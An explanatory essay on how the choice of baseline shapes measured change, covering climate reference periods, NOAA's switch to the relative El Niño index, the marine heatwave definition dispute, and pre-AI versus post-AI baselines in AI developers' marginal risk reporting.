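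The shape of the bell curve explains why. Suppose that a place warms by 0.5σ after an old reference period, that a new period is then centred on the warmer climate, and that the place warms by another 0.5σ:

| Share of days | Old climate | After 0.5σ of warming | After 1σ of warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, by the old threshold | 10% | 22% | 39% |
| Hot, by the new threshold | 4% | 10% | 22% |
| Cold, by the old threshold | 10% | 4% | 1% |
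| Cold, by the new threshold | 22% | 10% | 4% |

During the second half of the warming, the share of hot days rises by 17 percentage points under the old threshold and 12 under the new one. The old threshold is now closer to the middle of the curve, where there are more days, so the same warming pushes more of them over it. With enough further warming, almost every day would exceed it, which is a central problem in the dispute about marine heatwaves. For cold days, the new threshold gives the larger change.

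Yosef, Aguilar and Alpert (2020), in *Is it possible to fit extreme climate change indices together seamlessly*, found much larger differences in real data. They noticed that two studies of Israel, covering almost the same years and similar stations, reported that warm spells were increasing by 8.03 and 0.63 days a decade. To find out why, they calculated trends for 1988–2017 from one set of 24 stations with two reference periods. Days in warm spells increased by 8.03 a decade with 1961–1990 as the reference period, but by only 1.5 with 1988–2017. Days in cold spells fell by 2.04 a decade with the older period and by 6.76 with the newer one. An analyst could therefore report mainly more heat or mainly less cold from the same data, depending on the reference period.

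A weather service that updates the reference period for these counts should therefore recalculate the whole series, and even then it can't compare the new trend with the old one. The Met Office Hadley Centre's *HadEX3*, a global dataset of climate extremes, provides all its indices with a 1961–1990 reference period and some with 1981–2010 as well.

Some measures of heat need no reference period. One is the temperature of each year's hottest day, whose trend the IPCC maps alongside the trend in days above the 1961–1990 90th percentile. Another is the number of days above a set temperature. Dunn, Herold and colleagues, in *Observed Global Changes in Sector-Relevant Climate Extremes Indices*, found that days above 30 °C had increased virtually everywhere, so the rise in hot extremes can't be a product of the reference period. But 30 °C is ordinary in Khartoum and almost unknown in Reykjavik,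 so researchers who want to know how unusual the heat is for each place still have to choose a reference period.

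## El Niño, where the warming trend is removed on purpose

Forecasters who track El Niño also measure temperatures against a reference period, but they want to keep long-term warming out of the result. El Niño warms the central and eastern tropical Pacific when the trade winds, which blow from the east, weaken and let warm surface water spread eastward. During La Niña, the winds are stronger and the water is cooler. The Pacific swings between the two every two to seven years, and each usually peaks between November and February.

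Rainfall over the tropical Pacific shifts with the warm water, and this changes the weather on every inhabited continent. WMO's *Understanding ENSO Indices in a Warming Climate* (2026) describes how El Niño and La Niña forecasts help governments decide when to start emergency plans, aid agencies decide when to send supplies ahead, and farmers choose between drought-resistant crops and those that need more water. They all need to know whether the rainfall is about to shift. Uniform warming across the tropics doesn't cause this kind of shift, so an index that rose with general warming would produce false alarms.

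### The Oceanic Niño Index

Until February 2026, NOAA's official measure of El Niño was the Oceanic Niño Index. It uses the sea surface temperature in Niño-3.4, a box of the central Pacific (5°N–5°S, 120°W–170°W). Forecasters subtract the thirty-year average for each calendar month, then average the anomalies over overlapping three-month seasons, such as October–December and November–January. Five seasons in a row at +0.5 °C or more make an El Niño, and five at −0.5 °C or less make a La Niña.

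The ratings depend heavily on which thirty years are used as the reference period. In *A Relative Sea Surface Temperature Index for Classifying ENSO Events*, L'Heureux, Tippett and colleagues (2024) rated every season since 1950 against a series of reference periods. With 1931–1960 as the reference, the record had more and longer El Niños and fewer La Niñas. With 1991–2020, it had more and longer La Niñas. According to a University of Miami page, if the reference period were 1851–1880, "we would be in a perpetual El Niño".

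NOAA responded by giving each five-year block of the record its own reference period, centred as closely as possible on those years. The Climate Prediction Center's *Description of Changes to ONI* gives the example of 2001–2005, which forecasters will always compare with 1986–2015. They therefore rate each event against the climate of its own time, and later warming can't change the rating.

A centred period includes years after the event, so it isn't available in real time. The one for 2016–2020 is 2001–2030, which won't be complete until the end of 2030. In the meantime, forecasters use the latest thirty years available and revise the ratings every five years. In December 2025, they were still using 1991–2020, whose midpoint was twenty years earlier. WMO puts the warming of the tropical oceans at about 0.11 °C a decade, or 0.22 °C over those twenty years. If the Niño-3.4 region had warmed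 at that rate, an El Niño would have needed to be 0.28 °C warmer than the current climate to reach the threshold, and a La Niña 0.72 °C cooler.

This lag may have had serious consequences in 2016. The central Pacific was cool, but forecasters compared it with 1986–2015, and the index barely passed −0.5 °C. NOAA declared a La Niña, but Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, whose threshold is 0.8 °C, did not. La Niña tends to bring drought to East Africa, and by June 2017 crop losses, livestock deaths and hunger had affected 26.5 million people in the Horn of Africa. WMO argues that a clearer signal could have led to earlier action, though it notes that unusual Indian Ocean temperatures also contributed to the disaster. Nobody knows how much more governments and aid agencies would have done with a stronger warning.

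### An El Niño that appeared six years late

The five-yearly revisions can also change how past winters are classified. In January 2026, the Climate Prediction Center moved its latest reference period from 1991–2020 to 1996–2025. Gujarat Weather's *A Historical El Niño (2019-2020) Created by a Climatology Update* (2026) reported that this change alone turned the winter of 2019–20 from neutral into a weak El Niño.

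NOAA's own figures confirm the new rating. In the Climate Prediction Center's *Cold & Warm Episodes by Season*, the five seasons from October–December 2019 to February–April 2020 now stand at 0.6, 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5 °C, so the winter only just qualifies as an El Niño. The evidence for the earlier neutral rating is Gujarat Weather's copy of the previous table. The explanation is plausible because NOAA says these updates change the values for recent years.

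A newer reference period is usually warmer, so fewer El Niños qualify, but Gujarat Weather found that this one was cooler. The update dropped 1991–1995, when El Niño conditions were common, and added 2021–2025, which began with two years of La Niña conditions. In NOAA's table, the index averages about +0.4 °C over the dropped years and −0.1 °C over the added years. Replacing five years out of thirty lowers the average by a sixth of the difference, or a little under 0.1 °C. This figure is rough because NOAA measured the two sets of years from different normals, but a small change was enough to move a winter this close to the threshold across it.

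Thirty years was evidently too short a period to average out the Pacific's natural swings. The cooler normal also means that lag can't fully explain why the old index has been running high, since a more recent average for the region would not have lowered it. The 2019–20 rating isn't final either, because forecasters will revise it once more when the 2001–2030 period is complete.

### Subtracting the rest of the tropics

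On 1 February 2026, NOAA switched to the Relative Oceanic Niño Index, which it announced in the National Weather Service's *Public Information Statement 26-05* (2026). Geert Jan van Oldenborgh and colleagues had proposed the method in 2021, and L'Heureux and colleagues simplified it. The weather services of Australia and New Zealand had already adopted it, and India was considering it, according to PreventionWeb. The formula is

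relative index = (A − T) × k,

where A is the anomaly in the Niño-3.4 region and T is the average anomaly of all tropical oceans between 20°N and 20°S. The scaling factor k is the standard deviation of A divided by the standard deviation of A − T.

The tropics as a whole tend to be warm when the Niño-3.4 region is warm, so subtracting T removes some of the region's variability. Without a correction, fewer events would reach 0.5 °C. Multiplying by k restores the original spread, so forecasters can keep their old thresholds. They calculate k separately for each time of year, and it is largest in March–May.

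Changing the reference period affects the relative index much less. Suppose the Niño-3.4 region is 1.0 °C above its normal and the tropics are 0.4 °C above theirs, a difference of 0.6 °C. If a new reference period is 0.3 °C warmer in both places, the anomalies fall to 0.7 and 0.1 °C, and the difference is still 0.6 °C. The difference stays exactly the same only if both have warmed equally. L'Heureux and colleagues found that the tropics had warmed somewhat faster than the Niño-3.4 region, so the relative index has drifted slightly downwards. The drift was statistically distinguishable from zero in only one of their three datasets.

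L'Heureux and colleagues preferred the relative index to subtracting a fitted trend line, the kind some weather services use to estimate today's climate. This was partly because nobody can be sure how to extend a fitted line to the present, but mainly for a physical reason. High in the tropical atmosphere, temperatures are nearly the same everywhere and depend on the average warmth of all the tropical oceans. Air rises and rain falls where the sea is warm compared with that average. If the whole tropics warm together, the air above warms too, and air is no more likely to rise over the Pacific than before.

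Rainfall records support this, though the improvement is modest. The relative index explains about 5 to 10 percentage points more of the year-to-year variation in rainfall over eastern Australia in winter and the southern United States in January–March. But models predict the relative index slightly less well than the old one for the first half of the year, because the general warmth of the tropics helped make the old index predictable. They predict both equally well for the second half.

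### Past events on both indices

These are the peak values of six events, from NOAA's table for the old index and the Climate Prediction Center's matching table for the relative one, in °C:

| Winter | Old index | Relative index |
|---|---|---|
| 1982–83 | +2.2 | +2.5 |
| 1997–98 | +2.4 | +2.4 |
| 2015–16 | +2.8 | +2.4 |
| 2016–17 | −0.6 | −1.1 |
| 2023–24 | +2.1 | +1.5 |
| 2024–25 | −0.4 | −1.1 |

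Of the three biggest El Niños in the table, 2015–16 was clearly the strongest on the old index, but the three are almost equal on the relative index. The La Niña of 2016–17 passes both the American and Australian thresholds.

Subtraction and scaling lowered the peak of the 2023–24 El Niño from +2.1 to +1.5 °C, and WMO reports that it dropped from among the five strongest to tenth place. Without scaling, this difference would mean that the tropical oceans were 0.6 °C warmer than normal. Since k is greater than 1, they must have been warmer than that. If k was 1.2, for example, T was 0.85 °C, because (2.1 − 0.85) × 1.2 = 1.5. This ignores a small difference between the reference periods of the two indices.

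The relative index removes any temperature change that the tropical oceans share, whatever its cause. NOAA's *Relative Oceanic Niño Index (RONI)* attributes the part removed from the 2023–24 peak to "general oceanic trends", which is only partly right. At 0.11 °C a decade, the tropics would have warmed by about 0.2 °C between the midpoint of 1991–2020 and the end of 2023, which is less than half the amount subtracted. The rest was extra warmth that the tropical oceans shared that winter, and the El Niño itself probably caused some of it.

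The relative index also removes shared cooling. Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines erupted in June 1991, and its haze cooled much of the world. In December–February 1991–92, the old index was +1.7 °C and the relative index was +2.3 °C. A cool tropical average makes the Pacific look warmer by comparison, which probably helps to explain why the following winter, 1992–93, counts as an El Niño under the relative index but not under the old one.

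That was the only El Niño winter NOAA added. It dropped three weak ones, 1958–59, 2014–15 and 2019–20. The January update had created one of these, which was therefore official for less than a month. A NOAA blog post that SnowBrains republished calls 2019–20 a "False positive El Niño" and says that the expected changes in winds and rainfall were missing in 2014–15. Among La Niña winters, NOAA dropped 1971–72 and 1974–75 and expected to add 2024–25 and 2025–26.

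Two of the lost El Niños were restored in August 2026, when NOAA moved the index to a new version of its sea temperature dataset because it was discontinuing the old one. *El Niño and La Niña Years and Intensities* (Null, 2026) shows that 1958–59 and 2014–15 count as weak El Niños again on the new version. In each case, one season rose from 0.4 °C to 0.5 °C, which completed the run of five. The relative index protects past ratings from changes of reference period, but not from corrections to the data. Because the threshold is strict, a correction of 0.1 °C can change whether a past event counts as an El Niño.

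### The El Niño of 2026

The two indices have differed since the start of 2026. In December–February, the old index was at −0.4 °C, which is neutral, while the relative index was at −0.9 °C, well within the La Niña range. By March–May, the old index had reached the El Niño threshold of +0.5 °C, while the relative index was at zero. In May–July, the old index was at +1.4 °C and the relative index was at +1.0 °C, according to the Climate Prediction Center's updated table and Null's table.

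The relative index reached +2.0 °C for August–October, as reported in the Climate Prediction Center's *ENSO* (2026) on 30 November. That is above the +1.8 °C that Null's table lists for the same season in 2015, but just below the +2.1 °C for 1997. A record would require a three-month value of at least +2.5 °C. On 12 November, the Climate Prediction Center's *El Niño/Southern Oscillation (ENSO) Diagnostic Discussion* (2026) put the chance of reaching that in October–December at about 60%, down from 83% in the October edition.

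WMO's *El Niño/La Niña Update (November 2026)* (2026), published on 3 December, already calls the current El Niño the strongest since 1950. Its key messages don't name the index behind that judgement. *UN Issues Stark 2027 Warning Over Record El Niño* (Dixon, 2026) reports that WMO expects the central and eastern equatorial Pacific to average 3.6 °C above normal from December to February. An ordinary anomaly like this includes warmth that the Pacific shares with other oceans. NOAA now subtracts that shared warmth.

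So both agencies may be right, because the water may be the warmest ever measured there during an El Niño while its contrast with the rest of the tropics is still short of the record. NOAA's measure is the better guide to shifts in rainfall, and WMO itself warned in an April briefing that apparent records on the old index may be due as much to an outdated baseline as to the event itself. But the relative index may soon show a record too, since it is still rising and a three-month average lags behind the latest month.

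### Comparing with the present instead of the past

The relative index compares the Pacific with other oceans at the same time, which neither a fixed nor a rolling baseline does. It still needs a reference period, because the Niño-3.4 region and the wider tropics have different seasonal cycles. Their normal temperatures can differ by up to 0.8 °C depending on the month, so forecasters have to convert both to anomalies before subtracting one from the other. But the choice of period matters much less, and the comparison does not go out of date.

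Readings of the relative index are harder to interpret. In the winter of 2024–25 the index was −1.1 °C, but the central Pacific was only about 0.4 °C colder than normal. Most of the remaining difference came from unusually warm water elsewhere. The index would therefore mislead someone who wanted to know the temperature of the Pacific, but it is the right measure for predicting rain. The National Weather Service found that over the year before the switch it had matched tropical rainfall and winds better than the old index.

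The relative index also can't show warming that affects all the tropical oceans equally. If they all warmed by 1 °C, the index wouldn't change. NOAA designed it that way and still publishes the old index for people who need it, but the old index doesn't show the total warming either, because its baseline is rolling. Comparing a measurement with current conditions elsewhere is useful when the effects depend on the difference, as tropical rainfall does. It is the wrong choice when the effects depend on the absolute level, such as whether a fish can survive the heat or how dangerous an AI model is when other models are becoming more capable too.

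## The dispute over how to define marine heatwaves

A marine heatwave is a spell of unusually warm seawater. Scientists disagree about whether to compare the water's temperature with a fixed past period or with the recent climate. These events can be very destructive. In 2013, an area of the northeast Pacific over three times as large as Texas, known as the Blob, warmed by nearly 3 °C. The warm water spread along the west coast of North America over the next 18 months, seabirds starved, and Pacific cod stocks collapsed.

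Most researchers use a definition that Alistair Hobday and colleagues proposed in 2016. *Marine Heatwaves in the Arabian Sea* (2026) sets out the usual steps. For each calendar day, researchers pool the temperatures from an 11-day window around that date in every year of the reference period, find the 90th percentile, and smooth the resulting thresholds over 31 days. A heatwave is any run of at least five days above the threshold, and two runs separated by two days or less count as one. The standard reference period is fixed at 1982–2011, the first thirty full years of satellite measurements.

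The threshold varies with the season, so a warm spell in January can count as a heatwave even though the water is far colder than in an ordinary July. Giménez, Boersma and Wiltshire (2024) point out in *A multiple baseline approach for marine heatwaves* that a winter heatwave might be irrelevant for some fish but important for species that need cold winters to reproduce.

### The 2023 exchange

Amaya, Jacox and colleagues (2023), in *Marine heatwaves need clear definitions so coastal communities can adapt*, objected to the fixed baseline. One of their examples was an official report on New England's waters, which found that the Gulf of Maine had been in a marine heatwave for more than 80% of 2021. The gulf had been warming by more than 0.3 °C a decade. A fisheries manager who read only the report could have pictured a series of short bursts of heat, when much of the heat above the baseline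 came from steady warming.

The two problems call for different responses. Fishers can stop fishing for a few weeks during a brief heatwave. If the water is warming permanently, they may need to move to new fishing grounds or catch different species, with the permits and gear that requires.

Amaya and colleagues proposed keeping the term "marine heatwave" for water that is extremely warm compared with a recent, moving baseline. They would call the slow change in ocean temperature a "long-term temperature trend", and the two combined "total heat exposure", measured from a fixed threshold. They compared the combination to a storm surge on top of a slowly rising sea. They also feared that people would stop paying attention to marine heatwaves if scientists described the ocean as extremely warm all the time.

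Alex Sen Gupta and colleagues replied the same year. According to Smith and colleagues, Sen Gupta's group argued that the fixed baseline was already so widely used that giving "marine heatwave" a new meaning would cause confusion. The change would also obscure the link between damage to marine life and the growing amount of time the sea spends above its historical thresholds. People who had heard for years that marine heatwaves were getting worse would start to hear that they had hardly changed, and might conclude that scientists were unsure about the warming.

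Amaya and Sen Gupta both co-wrote *Baseline matters*, the 2025 paper by Smith and colleagues. *Baseline matters* uses "marine heatwave" for every kind of baseline because its authors still disagreed about the name. Neither camp wants to stop measuring total heat, so the dispute is mainly about which measure to call a "marine heatwave" in public. American practice has already moved towards Amaya's side. The team behind the New England report decided to use a shifting baseline for heatwaves from 2023 and to report temperatures against a fixed baseline separately.

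### When the heatwave never ends

The strongest technical objection to a fixed baseline is saturation. As the sea warms, it spends more of the year above the old threshold, and eventually almost all of it. Separate heatwaves merge as this happens, so their number can fall while the heat increases, and if the sea never drops below the threshold, it has a single permanent heatwave.

The ocean saturates sooner than the land because its temperature varies less. According to Amaya and colleagues, heatwaves on land tend to be about 5 °C warmer than usual, compared with about 1–2 °C at sea. Suppose daily temperatures follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.7 °C at sea and 3 °C on land. After 2 °C of warming, 94% of days at sea but only 27% of days on land would be above the old 90th percentile.

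The Mediterranean is warming by about 0.04 °C a year. In *Assessing marine heat waves in the Mediterranean Sea*, Rosselló, Pascual and Combes (2023) applied a fixed baseline to projections from 22 climate models. Even with rapid cuts in emissions, 90% of the models predicted an average of more than 189 heatwave days a year by 2050. Rosselló and colleagues concluded that only a moving baseline can keep marine heatwaves rare, and they consider rarity part of what "extreme" means.

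Rarity matters if the purpose is to pick out unusual events. But Smith and colleagues note that saturation may correctly reflect the growing damage from a warmer ocean. If a seagrass meadow dies above a certain temperature, an alarm that stays on while the water is above that temperature is accurate, but it no longer distinguishes a bad year from a catastrophic one.

### Adding levels to the scale

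One remedy is to keep the fixed baseline and add higher thresholds, much as the designers of AI tests can add harder questions when models answer nearly all the old ones. In 2018 Hobday and colleagues introduced four categories, based on the gap between the average temperature and the 90th percentile. A heatwave is moderate at one to two times this gap above the average, strong at two to three, severe at three to four, and extreme beyond that. If temperatures follow a bell curve, these are the shares of days that reach each category as the average warms:

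| Warming since the reference period | Moderate or higher | Strong or higher | Severe or higher | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1σ | 39% | 6% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| 2σ | 76% | 29% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 3σ | 96% | 67% | 20% | 2% |

After 3σ of warming, the moderate threshold is nearly useless for telling days apart, but the severe one still works well. With more warming, almost every day will exceed the severe threshold too, so the categories only postpone the problem. They are still easier to estimate from a short record than a higher percentile such as the 99th, because they need only the average and the 90th percentile.

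Coral Reef Watch, the NOAA programme that monitors heat stress on reefs by satellite, extended its scale in a similar way. It measures stress in degree heating weeks, which combine how far the water temperature has risen above a reef's usual summer maximum with how long it has stayed there over the past twelve weeks. Four weeks at 2 °C above the maximum count as 8 degree heating weeks.

Until 2023 the scale stopped at Alert Level 2, which covered everything from 8 degree heating weeks upwards. That year, extreme heat built up in the eastern tropical Pacific and the Caribbean. Entire reefs bleached, meaning that the corals lost the algae they live on, and some suffered widespread death, according to *NOAA Coral Reef Watch extends alert scale following extreme coral heat stress*. The programme added three levels on 15 December 2023. Slides from NOAA (2024) give the thresholds and the damage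 to expect:

| Alert level | Degree heating weeks | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 8 | Bleaching across the reef |
| 2 | 8 to 12 | Bleaching, and death of heat-sensitive corals |
| 3 (new) | 12 to 16 | Death of corals of several species |
| 4 (new) | 16 to 20 | Death of more than 50% of corals |
| 5 (new) | over 20 | Death of more than 80% of corals |

NOAA Coral Reef Watch added the new levels without changing the old thresholds. It told reef managers that any action they would previously have taken at Level 2 still applied, and that they might need to discuss what to do at Levels 3 to 5. Managers can also still compare 2023 with earlier years, which would have been harder if the programme had raised the baseline.

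Each coral level corresponds to a degree of damage, whereas Hobday's categories are multiples of a statistical gap. This gives the coral scale a natural top, because few corals are left to damage once more than 80% are dead. But Level 5 could become common, since twelve weeks at an average of 1.7 °C above the usual summer maximum are enough to reach it.

### How the baseline changes the trend

To compare the baselines, Smith and colleagues generated thousands of artificial temperature records for one patch of ocean. The water warmed by 3 °C over 200 years, slowly at first and then faster, with realistic seasons and random variation. In some runs the variation also grew, so that its standard deviation doubled between 1900 and 2100. They counted every day above the 90th percentile, without requiring five in a row:

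| Baseline | Only the average rises | Variability rises too |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed (1982–2011) | Heatwave days increase towards saturation | Days increase faster at first, then more slowly |
| Detrended | Heatwave days stay at 10% | Heatwaves become more frequent, longer and more intense |
| Shifting (preceding thirty years) | Heatwave days rise from about 15% in 1931 to 20% in 2100 | Heatwaves become more intense, with little further change in frequency or length |

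When temperatures become more variable, a shifting threshold rises too, so about the same share of days exceeds it, but by a larger margin. With a fixed baseline, growing variability eventually slows saturation, because larger cold spells interrupt the heat more often.

The shares of 15% and 20% are above 10% because the shifting baseline lags behind the warming, and the lag grows as the warming speeds up. But Smith and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Wang and colleagues in which accelerating warming produced a false downward trend under a shifting baseline. The two results probably differ because a shifting baseline introduces two opposing errors.

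The lag makes too many days count as heatwaves. The thirty years of warming within the reference period have the opposite effect, because they spread out its temperatures and raise the 90th percentile. Both errors grow with the speed of warming. If the reference period comes before the year in question, the lag has the larger effect and heatwave days increase. Centring the period on that year removes almost all of the lag, so heatwave days decrease.

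Suppose that σ, the standard deviation of the water's temperature around its average, stays at 0.5 °C while warming speeds up from 0.1 to 0.4 °C a decade. The share of heatwave days falls from about 10% to 6% if the baseline is a thirty-year period centred on each date, but rises from 16% to 37% if it is the preceding thirty years. Neither trend reflects a change in variability. Smith and colleagues recommend detrending the data before applying a shifting baseline, which removes both errors if the trend is estimated correctly. Giménez and colleagues had another reason to avoid a centred period, which would imply that animals were responding to temperatures that hadn't happened yet.

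Detrending can also create false heatwaves. In *An increase in marine heatwaves without significant changes in surface ocean temperature variability*, Xu, Newman and colleagues showed that faster warming in recent decades can by itself look like growing variability. A straight line fitted to accelerating warming is too low at both ends of the record, so the latest years seem unusually warm even after detrending.

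The baselines already give different results in seas that are warming quickly. Smith and colleagues used a fixed, a detrended and a shifting baseline to map a heatwave in the Tasman Sea, between Australia and New Zealand, as it stood on 19 December 2015. All three maps use the same water temperatures, but the fixed baseline includes the warming since 1982–2011 in the heatwave's intensity, while the other two leave most of it out.

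In the Balearic Sea, around Mallorca, the choice of baseline affects which year had the longer heatwaves. Fernández-Álvarez, Barceló-Llull and Pascual (2025), in *Tracking marine heatwaves in the Balearic Sea*, found that heatwaves lasted 39 days on average in 2022 and 29 in 2003 when measured from a fixed baseline. With a moving baseline of the preceding twenty years, they averaged 29 days in 2022 and 50 in 2003. With detrended data, they averaged 23 days in both years. The total for 2022 was 194 heatwave days with the fixed baseline, about 142 with the moving one and 107 with detrended data.

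A longer record from the North Sea shows that a shifting baseline doesn't always remove every trend. Giménez and colleagues used daily readings from the German island of Helgoland for 1962–2018 and found 153 heatwaves with a fixed baseline and 106 with a shifting one. The shifting baseline removed the increase in the number of heatwaves per year, but the heatwaves still became longer. Some of this lengthening may be due to the baseline's lag, because the water there has warmed considerably since the 1990s.

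### Which definition fits the damage

Smith and colleagues checked the first 100 Google Scholar results for "marine heatwaves". Of these, 96 used only a fixed baseline, two used only a detrended one, and two compared them. This supports Sen Gupta's point that a new definition would conflict with most published work. It is little evidence of which definition is better, and Smith and colleagues write that precedent isn't a sufficient reason to keep a definition.

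The record of ecological damage is better evidence. Heatwaves have caused losses of corals, kelp and other habitat-forming species in a growing number of places each year. Mass deaths of marine animals have become more frequent and severe, and heatwaves have closed several American fisheries over the past decade. Heatwaves measured against a fixed baseline have also increased, but those measured after removing the warming trend don't show a rise that matches the general increase in damage.

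Smith and colleagues describe this match as qualitative, and it is a weak test because any two things that have increased since the 1980s would match in the same way. Some of the increase in recorded damage may also come from closer attention, since scientists only began to use the term "marine heatwave" in 2011. A stronger test would check whether, across individual years and places, heat above the old threshold predicts deaths better than heat above the recent average. Still, heat above the recent average can't serve as the only warning if it stays flat while damage grows.

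The fixed baseline's failure to separate warming from short-term variation is also easier to repair. Marcos, Amores and colleagues (2025), in *Global warming drives a threefold increase in persistence*, reconstructed the sea temperatures that would have occurred since 1940 in a stable climate, then compared them with the real ones. They attribute a threefold increase in heatwave duration and a 1 °C rise in intensity to global warming. Researchers can therefore keep the fixed baseline and still report how much of the change comes from warming.

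### How fast the baseline should move

The best baseline for measuring a risk depends on how quickly the thing at risk can adapt. Suppose the sea warms by 0.2 °C a decade and a species' heat tolerance rises by 0.05 °C a decade. After fifty years, the sea is 1.0 °C warmer, but the species can tolerate only 0.25 °C more, so its safety margin has shrunk by 0.75 °C. A fixed baseline would show 1.0 °C of extra heat, overstating the loss by 0.25 °C, while a detrended baseline would show none, understating it by 0.75 °C. Only a baseline that rises with the species' tolerance, by 0.05 °C a decade, would show the correct loss.

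The baseline should therefore move only as fast as whatever is at risk can adapt. Smith and colleagues call a threshold that follows a species' assumed rate of adaptation an "adaptation-adjusted baseline". They report that species can adapt to extreme conditions over a few to hundreds of generations. A generation lasts hours for some microbes and decades for whales, so adaptation can take from weeks to centuries.

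For slow-growing corals, the criterion favours a fixed baseline. A coral with a ten-year generation has only three generations in a thirty-year reference period, so a baseline that moved with the climate would shift faster than the coral could adapt. Amaya and colleagues also accept fixed thresholds for studying corals.

However, a reef can seem to adapt when its most sensitive corals die. NOAA warns that severe mortality can occur at Alert Level 2 on a reef going through its first such event, or among sensitive corals such as *Acropora*. The survivors may then withstand the next heatwave better. Raising the baseline to suit them would be reasonable for predicting further deaths, but it would hide the loss of the original reef. Anyone who applies the criterion has to distinguish adaptation from the loss of the most sensitive organisms.

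Plankton are at the other extreme. An alga that divides once a day goes through a hundred generations in little more than three months and about 11,000 in thirty years, so it may adapt faster than a thirty-year shifting baseline moves. But a species that can keep up with gradual warming may not survive a sudden jump in temperature. Amaya and colleagues make this point about market squid and sardines, which are short-lived. For such species, the heatwaves to worry about are those measured against the recent climate.

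Fishers adapt through distinct decisions, such as switching to a new species, so a fishery's baseline should move in steps. In the Gulf of Maine, the 2012 heatwave made lobsters moult early, and their price collapsed. Fishers there now find warm-water fish and squid more often, according to the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution (WHOI, 2025). A fleet that has the boats, permits and buyers for the new catch should compare each season with the years since it switched, but a fleet that can only catch lobster still needs the older baseline. The new baseline describes the risk to the fishers' income, not the risk to the cold-water species they used to catch, which may still be in trouble.

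Forecasts depend heavily on whether marine life is assumed to adapt. *Projecting Impacts of Marine Heatwaves and Their Effects on Long‐Term Changes* (Guibourd de Luzinais, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) simulates the total mass of marine animals under high emissions. It uses a fixed baseline to represent life that can't adapt to long-term warming and a thirty-year moving baseline to represent life that can. In the central case with the fixed baseline, heatwaves removed a little over 2% of this mass per degree of global warming, on top of the losses from gradual warming. At 2 °C of global warming, using the moving baseline roughly halved the extra loss from heatwaves in the climate model the paper maps in most detail.

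That reduction shows how much the model's results depend on assuming that marine life will adapt. It isn't evidence that it will, because Guibourd de Luzinais and colleagues built adaptation into the moving baseline, and their model applies the extra deaths only on days that count as heatwaves.

Researchers who study the causes of heatwaves have a different reason to remove the warming trend. *Marine Heatwaves in the Arabian Sea* detrends its data to isolate what drives individual events and how they affect rainfall. How fast fish adapt is irrelevant to that purpose, as it is to an El Niño forecast.

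Later work has moved away from a single definition for every purpose. Fernández-Álvarez and colleagues suggest moving or detrended baselines for adaptable species and fixed ones for species sensitive to a critical temperature. A 2025 commentary by researchers at WHOI and San Diego State University also calls for methods suited to each region and ecosystem. The researchers found that the choice matters greatly in the Gulf of Maine but much less in the Gulf of Mexico.

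Matching the baseline to adaptation is difficult mainly because scientists seldom know how fast a species can adapt. *Parrotfish demonstrate little behavioural shift during marine heatwaves* compares fixed and detrended definitions and notes that it remains unclear which is better for assessing how organisms respond. Smith and colleagues consider a fixed baseline the cautious choice when the rate of adaptation is unknown, because damage has been rising. They recommend giving decision-makers results from several baselines, so that a fisheries manager can plan for both the best case, in which marine life keeps pace with the warming, and the worst, in which it doesn't adapt at all.

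## Which baseline AI developers use to judge added risk

Marine scientists disagree about which baseline to use, and a company about to release an AI model faces a similar choice. It can compare the harm people could do with the model to the harm they could have done in some past year, or to the harm they can already do with models on the market. Either comparison gives a marginal risk, the risk the model adds relative to a stated baseline. Total risk is the risk from all sources.

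Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, named the two options. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI, for example by assuming that people have only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available, so it moves with each release. The name "pre-AI" is loose, since millions of people were using chatbots in 2023, but the fixed year matters more than the name.

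*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group in London, covers one kind of post-AI baseline, the competitor's model. It also lists human performance and the company's own previous model as possible baselines. A competitor's model is the hardest of these to use because the company has to assess a product it doesn't control.

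### Why developers measure added risk

Williams and colleagues explain that the total risk from a model is difficult to quantify because catastrophes are rare, depend on circumstances and leave little evidence to calculate from. For example, nobody knows how many people will try to make a biological weapon next year, so nobody can say how many will succeed with a chatbot's help.

Comparing success rates with and without the new model avoids part of this problem. If N people a year make an attempt and each succeeds with probability s, the expected number of successes is N × s. If a new model raises s from 10% to 14%, that number rises by 40%, whatever N is. Developers can estimate the change in s by giving one group of volunteers the new model and another group only older tools, then counting how many in each group complete a harmless task of similar difficulty.

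The 40% doesn't show whether the total is acceptable, though, because that depends on N, which has dropped out of the calculation. The figure also holds only if the model doesn't lead more people to try.

Comparisons are useful for more ordinary risks too. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, consider organisations that want to replace an existing process with an AI system. Often they can't score either one against the right answers, because the outcomes arrive late, cost too much to check or never become known. It is more practical to compare the new system with the old process, which is the obvious baseline. Developers of the most advanced models have no such obvious baseline, and the one they choose can decide whether a model passes.

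### Ten releases that all pass

Alaga and Chen warn that with post-AI baselines, each model may look safe as a small addition while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. Suppose that developers agree on a limit. A new model may raise an amateur's chance of completing a dangerous task by at most 5 percentage points over the best model already available. In the starting year, without AI, the chance is 10%. Ten releases follow, each adding 4 points, and then an eleventh that merely matches the tenth:

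| Release | Chance of success | Added over the best existing model | Added over the starting year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 4 points | 4 points |
| 2 | 18% | 4 points | 8 points |
| 5 | 30% | 4 points | 20 points |
| 6 | 34% | 4 points | 24 points |
| 10 | 50% | 4 points | 40 points |
| 11 | 50% | 0 points | 40 points |

Every release passes, but after the tenth, an amateur's chance has risen 40 percentage points since the starting year, to five times its original level. In the same way, a rolling climate normal gives a steady anomaly while the temperature keeps rising. With a limit of 20 points above the starting year's level, the sixth release would have failed.

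Weather services update their normals on a fixed schedule, but the AI baseline moves with each release, which is a weakness. If developers release models twice as often and each still adds 4 points, the risk grows twice as fast and every model passes. A developer whose new model adds 8 points could also release a half-finished version first, so that both releases pass.

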